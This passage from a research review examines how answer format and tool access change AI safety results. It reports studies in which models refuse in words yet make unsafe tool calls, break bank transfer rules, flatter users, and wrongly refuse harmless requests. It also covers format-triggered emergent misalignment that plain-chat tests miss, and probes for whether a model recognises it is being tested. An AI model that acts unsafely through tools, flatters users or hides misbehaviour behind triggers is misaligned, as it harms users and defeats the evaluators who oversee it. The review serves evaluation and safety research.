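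The small average gain on sycophancy combines large changes in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Opus and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama. An exploratory analysis suggests that the changes depended on what the smaller questions contained. In half of Opus's cases, these questions repeated the user's political views, values or opinions. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer in only 18.7 percent of those cases, compared with 46.0 percent of the others. A scaffold can therefore change a safety score by passing on too much information as well as too little.

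Changing the answer format reduced GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 57.2 to 26.6 percent, but it also reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 88.1 to 62.3 percent.

### A tested model helped build the study

Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, was his main tool for building the scaffolds, scoring software and statistical analysis, and for preparing the manuscript. Opus also had the highest overall safety score, and small choices in the prompts or scoring may have suited its way of answering.

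The scoring software could not read 70.5 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to the sycophancy questions and counted them as sycophantic. Gemini's score for direct calls was 6.0 percent with those replies and 31.2 percent without them. In a side experiment, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" at the start of a reply for an answer letter. The resulting 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds shrank to 15 points after the program was fixed.

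The main results do not depend on Opus. Without it, the drop under map-reduce is 8.0 points instead of 7.3. Gringras writes that he left Opus out of the format comparison as a safeguard, but the published results include it. Without Opus, the average gap on bias stays at about 16 points, and the gap on sycophancy falls from about 20 points to about 16. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which could affect Opus's score in either direction. Repeating the study with software built independently of any tested model would be a stronger check than these recalculations.

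Gringras recommends that developers publish scores for both multiple-choice and open questions. Model cards are the reports that companies publish about their models, and none of the major ones he reviewed states which format produced a score. Multiple-choice scores are more relevant for a shop whose software accepts only "approve", "deny" or "escalate", while open-question scores are more relevant for a chat assistant.

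### Recognizing a test by its format

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If a model acts more safely during tests because of it, its score will overstate how safely it acts in real use.

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt is a test. They usually train it on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. These differ in format as well as purpose, so a probe that learned only to spot lettered options and rigid templates would look just as accurate as one that detected when the model recognized a test.

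*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied whether a prompt came from a test separately from whether it was formatted like a benchmark question. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, opening lines from a dialogue test, real user requests, and such requests rewritten by another model as benchmark questions. The benchmark questions and the real requests were similar in length, so a probe could not use length to tell them apart.

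| Prompt | Flagged as a test, usual training | Flagged as a test, training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe flagged nearly every real request in benchmark format and none of the casual test prompts, so it was detecting the format. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, which suggests the probe responded to the template rather than the writing style.

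Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the false alarms from 94.5 to 7.2 percent. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the underlying difference between a test and real use, but the probe may instead have learned to tell the four sources apart. The casual test prompts are single opening lines of dialogues, which give a model little reason to think it is being tested. The improved probe also flagged none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, though these are tests too. The experiment is strong evidence against the usual way of training probes, but weaker evidence that the new way detects evaluation awareness.

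*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same four kinds of prompt to test whether open-weight models themselves can tell tests from real use. The measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. In 32 valid runs, the best model reached only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508 on these prompts, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where format and purpose go together.

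Their other results suggest that format is not the only factor. When they reworded another set of test-like and real-use prompts without changing the meaning, Gemma's accuracy at classifying them fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. But a probe trained on the model's internal activity under the original wording still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This test did not vary format and purpose independently, so the probe may have relied on topics or other features that survive rewording.

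Nayan and colleagues also shifted Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity along the direction that separates tests from real use. This changed how often the model complied with harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Pushing the model toward "test" made it comply more often, the opposite of what we would expect if it behaved better when tested.

Models complied with fewer harmful requests both when the prompt mentioned a test and when it described the situation as real. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests when the prompt said neither, 13.2 percent when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real.

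Evaluation awareness is also a poor explanation for Gringras's results. Multiple-choice questions look more like a test than open ones do, so if the models had behaved better because they recognized a test, multiple choice should have produced the safer scores.

### Repaired formatting counted as self-correction

Researchers can also mistake a change in format for an improvement in reasoning. Chen and colleagues found this in self-correction experiments, where a model reviews its own answer and may revise it.

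The researchers' original prompts, for example, showed a placeholder where the answer should go, and models sometimes copied it instead of filling it in. The review prompt also encouraged long replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer. Many revised answers were therefore unreadable, which made self-correction appear to do harm. After the researchers repaired the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable replies were first answers. Self-correction then appeared to help because the review gave the model a second chance to write a readable answer. When both answers were readable, the effect of self-correction was small under both sets of prompts.

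To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues kept the models' original reasoning and used constrained decoding to add a readable final answer. This closed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent effect of self-correction and the effect among readable answers. The added answer is new output, so it does not prove what the model had previously concluded.

In a smaller check on two much larger models, self-correction seemed to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable. Most of these data sets had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' standard, so this result is tentative. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed readable answers, often for the worse.

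### A final answer line in studies of reasoning

Studies of *faithfulness* test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A common method is to introduce errors into one part of a worked solution, give it to the model and measure how much accuracy falls. If errors near the end reduce accuracy most, the late steps seem to matter most.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a single line can produce this result. Worked solutions in popular mathematics benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When that line was present, errors in the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points. The errors included changed numbers, which could make the answer line wrong, and the model had mostly been copying the wrong answer from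 that line.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line independently:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Wrong reasoning barely lowered accuracy when the answer line was right. Right reasoning made up for a wrong answer line only some of the time, but accuracy was much lower when both were wrong.

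The effect fades in larger models. In a similar test, where the reasoning was right but the answer line was wrong, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 repeated the wrong answer 30 percent of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1 percent. These experiments also had models read solutions rather than write their own. When Garcia checked models partway through their own reasoning, they had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5 percent of cases. A model may therefore need reasoning steps to reach its own answer but ignore the steps in a finished solution that already states one.

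## From refusing in words to refusing in action

Most safety tests score what a model writes. A safe-sounding reply is not enough when the model has tools, because software carries out a tool call regardless of the text around it. The shop's model could write "I can't approve this refund" but call `issue_refund` in the same reply and pay out 59 dollars.

Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on written refusals, which makes a sentence such as "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful request. A tool call begins with different tokens, and training examples without tools never require the model to choose between a written refusal and a call. The model may generalize from refusing in words to withholding the call, but the training doesn't guarantee it. A model can also write a refusal and then make the call.

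A model can remain reluctant when its output format changes. For example, the Claude models Usman tested broke a schema instead of inventing data. Experiments are needed to measure how often models that refuse in words also refuse when using tool calls.

### Matched requests with and without tools

In the most direct test, *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote harmful and harmless chat requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They matched each request with a version for a model with five tools from the same field, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in both versions.

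A short program used fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, based on the tool's name and the values the model had filled in. For example, it checked whether the call requested protected data or left a required approval field empty. The rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of runs with harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of the result. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat replies were refusals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 97.4 percent of a sample.

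*Conditioned divergence* is the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe call:

conditioned divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in chat but makes unsafe calls on 20 of those 80 when it has tools, its conditioned divergence is 25 percent. Under ordinary prompting, conditioned divergence ranged from 10 to 52 percent across the five models. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of unsafe calls among requests the model had not refused in chat.

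| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail to carry over into action. Within each model, chat refusals are still somewhat informative. All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on those they had not, and Llama did so less than half as often. The differences for Qwen and Command R are small enough to be due to chance.

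The measure counts only refused requests, so a model can't lower its score simply by refusing more or less often. But this also means each model is scored on a different set of requests. Mistral refused fewer than half, probably the most blatant ones, so its 29 percent isn't strictly comparable with Qwen's 52 percent.

Command R's low score mostly reflects how rarely it called tools. It called one on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it called one 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Llama. A shop that chose Command R for its safety record might find that it also fails to issue legitimate refunds.

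Safety reminders in the system prompt helped, but unevenly. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they cut conditioned divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, from 37 to 11 percent for Llama and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral.

### The tool prompts also named the tools

The two versions of a request differed in wording as well as output format. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts asked the model to use particular ones. Naming a tool suggests that using it is expected, which could by itself make the model less likely to refuse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording. The range of 10 to 52 percent therefore describes the whole change from a chat request to a tool request.

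An earlier experiment, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), compared prompts that named the tools with prompts that only described the goal. It tested six frontier models in February, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Under a neutral system prompt, naming the tools made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose rate of forbidden calls rose by about ten percentage points. The experiment could have missed smaller effects, and most of the prompts tried to manipulate the model, so the result may not hold for plain requests. All six models sometimes refused in their final text after making a forbidden call, which means the problem is not confined to small open-weight models.

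Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts identical and changed only whether the model had tools. In their simulated bank, the rules banned transfers over 1,000 dollars and splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63 percent of the simplest cases. The rate ranged from 12 to 85 percent when the request included a complication, such as arithmetic or an emergency.

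According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but the second model, Mistral 7B, broke the rules in text in up to 18 percent of cases, depending on the complication. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without tools can break a rule only by recommending a violation, whereas a model with tools needs only to enter the wrong amount.

One example printed by Yu and colleagues casts some doubt on how well the experiment controlled its conditions. They used the least random setting and gave the model the same information whether or not the bank would block a forbidden transfer, so the first call should normally be the same in both cases. In the example, the model first tried to send 2,000 dollars in one case and 1,000 in the other.

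### When the tools are only visible

If the presence of tools alone weakens refusals, refusals should weaken even when the prompt asks for prose. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It kept the text of each harmful request the same and changed only the system prompt, the list of tools and a closing instruction.

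| Model | Refused: no tools | Refused: tools visible, prose requested | Refused: told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and this decrease accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the total drop. In another version, the system prompt still told the model to carry out tasks through tool calls, which contradicted the request for prose, and the share rose to between 35 and 88 percent. That system prompt had little effect when the model had no tools, so describing the model as an agent does not explain the drop.

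In the conditions with tools, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a model as complying if it called the function that the harmful task required. A lower refusal rate in the middle column therefore means that models called the function even though the prompt had asked for prose. The result doesn't show whether the prose itself became less safe, because the researchers used a judge model to assess written answers only in the conditions without tools.

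Part of the drop could also come from requests becoming possible once the models had tools, with no change in the models' caution. The requests came from a benchmark for models with tools, and many make little sense without them. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded replies that cited only missing tools, but their detailed results still imply that the eight models refused between 23 and 61 percent of *harmless* requests when they had no tools. Many of the Llama models' refusals gave no reason, and some of those may have meant only that the model lacked the means to comply. Comparing refusals of harmless requests with and without tools would show how much of the drop this explains.

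On current evidence, making tools available weakens refusals in these models. Yu and colleagues found this effect when the prompts were identical, and Rodríguez and colleagues found it without any instruction to act. Explicitly telling the models to use the tools usually weakens refusals further, most of all in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. At the last token before the reply, this activity is a long list of numbers, x. They averaged x over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and took the direction from the second average to the first:

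r = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

The *refusal signal* for a prompt is the dot product x · r, which measures how far the activity lies in the direction r. Despite the signal's name, r comes from comparing kinds of request, not refusals with other replies. As a check, the researchers also compared harmful requests the model had refused with harmful requests it had answered. This gave a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.69 to 0.86, where 1 would mean identical.

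The signal was weaker with tools than without in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 (guessing would give 0.5). This is accurate enough to serve as a warning, but it would miss many cases.

To test whether the weakening causes unsafe calls, the researchers ran the model on a harmful tool prompt and replaced the weakened signal with its value from the matching chat prompt.

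| Model | Signal weaker with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring it | Prevented because the model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 20% | 13% |
| Command R7B | Yes | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 13% | 9% |

In models other than Gemma, restoring the signal prevented at most a third of unsafe calls, usually by stopping the model from making any call. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it picks.

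Gemma's 90 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on about 40 unsafe calls. Another test also suggests that the direction represents something different in this model. If the direction produces refusals, removing it should make them rarer. Removing it lowered the rate of chat refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma.

Making the signal stronger than normal exposed the same problem. In Mistral, a small increase cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests without reducing tool use on harmless ones. A larger increase cut unsafe calls to 1 percent, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 51 to 5 percent. With the larger increase, the shop's model would stop paying almost all refunds, including valid ones.

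Results from Rodríguez and colleagues complicate the idea that tools make a model less able to recognize harm. A direction in the models' internal activity that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat still separated them with tools, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. When the internal measure of harm was equally high in both settings, models refused less often with tools. The models apparently still detected the harm but were less likely to refuse because of it. Tools also shifted the models' activity about as far along randomly chosen directions as along the harm direction, so the weakening that Gupta and colleagues measured may be part of a general shift.

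### Written refusals next to harmful calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a second October paper, measured how often models refuse a request in writing while also calling a tool. Seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. Of the calls the models made, 33.6 percent came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 47 percent for Mistral Nemo.

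A model that fetches a page and then declines the task may have done no harm, because fetching a page changes nothing in the world. Calling a payment tool before declining would be much worse. The more serious finding is that, averaged over the seven models, a judge model rated 74.5 percent of the replies that followed the calls as harmful. The judge agreed with a human reader on 86 percent of a sample.

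Withholding the call does not make a model safe either. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8 percent of harmful requests, the best result in the group by that measure, but it answered many of the others from memory, and 67 percent of all its replies were harmful. An evaluation that checks only calls can therefore be as misleading as one that checks only text.

### Training on written refusals

Nawal and colleagues then tested whether training the models further to refuse in writing would reduce harmful tool calls. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the later test.

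The training carried over to tool calls in three models. The share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo. For harmless requests to summarize a page, these models still fetched it in 95 to 99 percent of cases, so training on 160 examples without tool calls evidently did not teach them to stop calling tools altogether.

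The training failed on four models. Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and Qwen2.5 7B began repeating the tokens of a tool call. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 81 percent. The test used one training recipe and one run per model, so other settings might have made the four failures succeed or the three successes fail.

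The link between refusing in words and withholding a call is therefore real but loose. In another experiment, Nawal and colleagues changed the models' activity along a direction linked to written refusals and compared the effect with that of a random direction. Calls on harmful requests fell by 71 points in Mistral Nemo but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B. Even in the three successful models, about 28 to 51 percent of harmful requests still led to a call after the refusal training. Training directly on when to withhold a call may work better, but Nawal and colleagues did not compare the two.

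### Narrow training and the format of the answer

Format can also affect how bad behavior spreads. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also gave dangerous advice and endorsed extreme views in conversations unrelated to code.

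*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that answer templates already affected the models' behavior in the 2025 experiments, which an overlapping group ran. The trained models misbehaved more when they had to answer in a form that resembled their training data, such as a Python template. In GPT-4o, misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts evoked a coding context.

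Dubiński and colleagues found that such a template can reveal misbehavior that an ordinary test misses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, and asked the models general questions, either plainly or with a system prompt telling them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time with the template, and GPT-4.1 did so 31 percent of the time. Without the template, the rates never exceeded 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code.

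Later training on harmless examples reduced the problem much further. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the template was 0.41 percent, still about ten times its rate without the template.

The Python template changes more than the format, because it also contains a comment about completing code. Another experiment isolates the effect of format better. It trained a model on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The trained model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for those markers, in which case 11 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned.

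Any feature that distinguishes the bad examples, not just output format, can apparently become a trigger. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes, and the trained model misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Output format is a likely trigger because training data from different sources often differ in format. An evaluator who asks every question in plain chat will never set off a format trigger.

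The kind of task also influences where misbehavior spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad examples of one task (such as giving advice or summarizing) in one subject (such as medicine or finance). The misbehavior spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. They varied the task, not the form of the answer, so this is only indirect evidence about format.

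### The same training content in another format

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data directly. They rewrote bad medical advice and a set of odd aesthetic preferences as Python functions that return the same content, and rewrote the insecure code as answers to people seeking programming advice. They then trained models on the original and rewritten sets and tested them with the general questions from the 2025 work. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

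The paper is inconsistent about the insecure code. Its introduction states that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format, which would mean that turning code into advice raised the misalignment rate. But a figure caption describes the rate dropping when the format was changed in either direction. If the introduction is right, the reason may be that advice resembles the test questions, but if the caption is right, rewriting may simply make the examples worse at teaching the behavior.

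The content also changed somewhat. In the printed example, the original code includes a security flaw without comment, while the advice version points out the flaw and tells the user that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Openly defending bad practice may teach a model something different from silently including it.

Li and colleagues' internal measurements offer separate evidence that format matters. For each trained Qwen model, they computed the direction in its activity that separates misaligned from normal answers. The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences, two unrelated subjects in a similar conversational format, had a cosine of 0.80. The directions for medical advice and the same advice written as code had a cosine of only 0.46. By this measure, models changed in more similar ways when trained on different content in a similar format than when trained on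 the same content in different formats.

The 52.5 percent drop does not show that reformatting made the training safer. Li and colleagues measured the drop with ordinary chat questions, and they also found that a trained model misbehaves more on prompts whose internal representation is closer to its training data. Code-format training might therefore leave a model that behaves better in chat but worse when answering in code, as the models with the Python template did. Testing both sets of models in both formats would show how much of the misbehavior had disappeared rather than shifted from chat to code.

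## Can format replace robust safety methods?

A *robust safety method* gives protection that holds across formats, models and situations other than those its developers tuned it on. Few methods fully meet that standard, and editing a schema costs almost nothing, so a developer may hope that a well-chosen format makes the harder work unnecessary. The argument for relying on format in this way needs four premises:

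1. The format moves the decision.
2. The developer knows beforehand which way it moves.
3. The effect lasts when the model, the task or the software changes.
4. The better answer reflects how the model will act elsewhere.

The first premise is often true. For example, required fields made GPT-5.5 invent reactions that it hardly ever invented in prose. But Huang's results on moral dilemmas suggest that format matters most when a model is nearly undecided, and a model inclined to do something dangerous may have a firmer preference. If its preference for a harmful option were as firm as in the earlier worked example, it would still choose that option almost 90% of the time under the safer format.

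Predicting the direction of the effect is harder. Le's longer field name helped some models and hurt others. A developer can measure the direction instead, but the measurement applies to one model and one task, and is useful only as long as the effect lasts.

The evidence that a better answer in one format carries over to others is also weak. The model that flattered users least in Gringras's multiple-choice questions was not the least flattering in the open questions. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, refusing a request in chat did not reliably prevent an unsafe tool call. A developer who relies on format for safety needs the improvement to carry over unless the model acts only through that format.

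### New models and unfamiliar tool formats

Newer models are not always better at following a given format. Ronacher's *Better Models* describes a case with Pi, software that lets a model edit code. Pi's editing tool accepts a list of changes, each with a field for the old text and one for the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this, and neither did the OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tried.

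The error never occurred on a fresh request to edit a file, but Opus 4.8 made it about 20 percent of the time when Ronacher continued one user's long session. A developer who tested the tool only with short prompts would have missed it. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the conversation halved the rate, and Anthropic's strict setting for tool calls eliminated the error.

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models with its own coding product, Claude Code, or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler structure, and its software silently discards unknown fields, so a model could be rewarded in training despite adding them. He can't check this, because Anthropic does not publish its training setup. In the calls he inspected, the old and new text were exactly right, so his case shows that a newer version of a model can follow a format less well, but not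 that the model's decisions changed.

### What changed in the models of late 2026

Providers can also withdraw a format. *The model that wouldn't be forced* (Cockayne, 2026) describes software that got JSON from Claude by offering it a single fake tool, `submit_response`, and forcing the model to call it. The tool never ran and served only to put the answer in the right fields. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 accepted such requests, but for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's service returns an error before the question reaches the model.

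When Cockayne tried making the tool optional, the model called it in both trials. He still switched to an enforced schema, so that the reply would be valid "because the API constrained it, not because the model chose to comply". The enforced schema worked on every model he tested.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the two models released in November 2026 also reject forced tool calls. The resulting error is inconvenient but easy to notice. Other changes cause no error but affect what the model does before it answers. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it did not keep Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

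Suppose the shop used such a line to get quick verdicts. After the update, the model would do hidden reasoning before giving each verdict, even with the same prompt and schema. That reasoning can change decisions, as it did in the moral dilemmas. The new verdicts may well be better, but the shop's old measurements would no longer apply to them. If the shop had also set a low limit on reply length, the reasoning could use up the limit and leave no room for a verdict.

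A model update can even remove schema enforcement, the strongest form of control. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys on Anthropic's platform can enforce a schema with Opus 5.5 but not with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to delete the setting and check the output in their own code. If a shop in this position moved to the more capable model, it would lose the guarantee that only listed verdicts can appear.

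Updates can also make a safety test's results misleading. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Opus 5 notes that with thinking turned off, the model occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. The shop's software would not carry out that call, so a test that counts only completed calls would record the formatting failure as a decision not to act.

Enforcing a format seems to transfer between models better than requesting one. Ubicloud, which hosts open-weight models, reports in *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* that constrained decoding makes every tool call match its schema in newer Kimi and DeepSeek models. This result covers the form of a call, not whether the model should have made it.

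There is less evidence on how decisions drift. Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that one format effect can fade while another persists, even when the model's name stays the same. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes a similar pattern over a longer period, in which later models depend less on carefully written examples than GPT-3 did but may still react to the requested output format and the available tools.

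### Rewording alignment tests

To count as lasting, an effect must also hold when the task changes, and rewording alignment tests has given noisy results. In a small experiment in 2026, researchers took seven prompts that test honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, produced 26 variations of each, ranging from typos to changes of tone, and gave them to 14 models. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the changes, and deeper changes did not consistently have larger effects. When a variation changed one model's score, the effect usually did not appear in other models or other tests.

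On sycophancy, nearly every model's score moved more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt, so chance alone doesn't explain the changes. Presenting the situation as hypothetical was the only variation that consistently increased sycophancy. It affected less capable models more, although a few older Llama models account for much of that trend. The experiment used only seven base prompts, so it can't establish how common such effects are, but it gives developers little reason to assume that a wording that improved one safety score will improve another.

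### When the format rules out the action

Even so, there is a good argument for relying on format. A model can't take an action that the format excludes, so the developer doesn't have to know which actions the model tends to choose or whether that will change in the next version. Training can't guarantee that a model will never take a given action. Even where refusal training worked in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, many harmful requests still led to a tool call.

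This argument holds only if the excluded action is the only danger and the model has no other way to cause the same result.

If a model only sorts the shop's incoming email into four folders, the worst it can do is misfile a message. An enforced list of those folders is then enough protection, and the shop does not need to know anything about the model's values.

The refund field only partly meets the conditions. Limiting it to "approve", "deny" and "escalate" rules out a double refund, but the more likely danger is an ordinary refund to someone who should not get one, and the list cannot prevent that because "approve" has to be an option. The second condition fails if the model can also issue store credit or email customers, because it could then give the money away as credit or promise it in an email. Even without a second tool, the condition can fail if an employee acts on the `reason`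 field, since a persuasive paragraph there can lead to a payment that the verdict did not authorize.

The exclusion also has to hold when the model changes. It is safest to enforce it in the program that pays the refunds. If that program ignores everything except the three verdicts and never pays more than the recorded price, it gives the same protection with any model, with or without constrained decoding. The protection then comes from limiting what the software will do, and the output format is only a convenient way to communicate with it.

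Several weak protections can also combine into a stronger one. Suppose the shop uses three checks and each misses 20 percent of wrongful approvals. If the checks fail independently, only 0.8 percent of wrongful approvals get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

But suppose that 15 percent of wrongful approvals involve a story convincing enough to get past every check, and that each check misses about 6 percent of the rest. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, but all three together miss about 15 percent, only slightly fewer than one check alone. Three format changes to the same prompt are likely to resemble this case, since the same model reads the same email each time. A longer field name, a payment limit and an employee who reviews large refunds are together closer to the independent case, because they fail for different reasons.

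### Combining answers from several formats

A developer can try to make a model's answer depend less on format instead of looking for the best format. *Mind Your Format* (2024) proposed averaging a model's predicted probabilities over several prompt templates. Averaging was more accurate than using a single template, but with only a few templates, one bad template could lower accuracy.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared this and other methods on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It varied punctuation, capitalization, spacing and option labels, and measured the *spread*, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. These variations mostly change the form of the question, so the results apply only indirectly to output formats.

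Averaging reduced the spread significantly in four of eight open-weight models but also lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues instead took a majority vote, which is less sensitive to one bad format. Across ten tasks per model, voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy almost unchanged.

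Voting requires a separate model call for each format, and it can't remove an error that all the formats share. If a model tends to say yes and every format uses the question "Do you approve the refund?", the vote will still be biased toward yes. For the shop, disagreement between formats may be more useful than the result of the vote, because it identifies the close cases that an employee should see.

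*Batch calibration* costs much less. It corrects each answer by the model's average tendency over a batch of cases:

adjusted score(v) = log p(v | this case) − average of log p(v | case) over the batch

Batch calibration reduced the spread in six of the eight open-weight models and raised accuracy in all of them. However, it assumes that each possible answer is correct about equally often. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct in 90 percent of cases, batch calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method.

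Suppose nine of ten refund requests deserve a denial. The model gives "deny" a probability of 0.9 for eight of them, 0.7 for the ninth, and 0.2 for the request that deserves approval. All ten verdicts are right. "Deny" has a high average because it is usually correct, but the method treats that as a bias. After the correction, the ninth request scores −0.08 for "deny" and 0.78 for "approve", so its verdict wrongly changes to approval. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer.

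### Training on several formats

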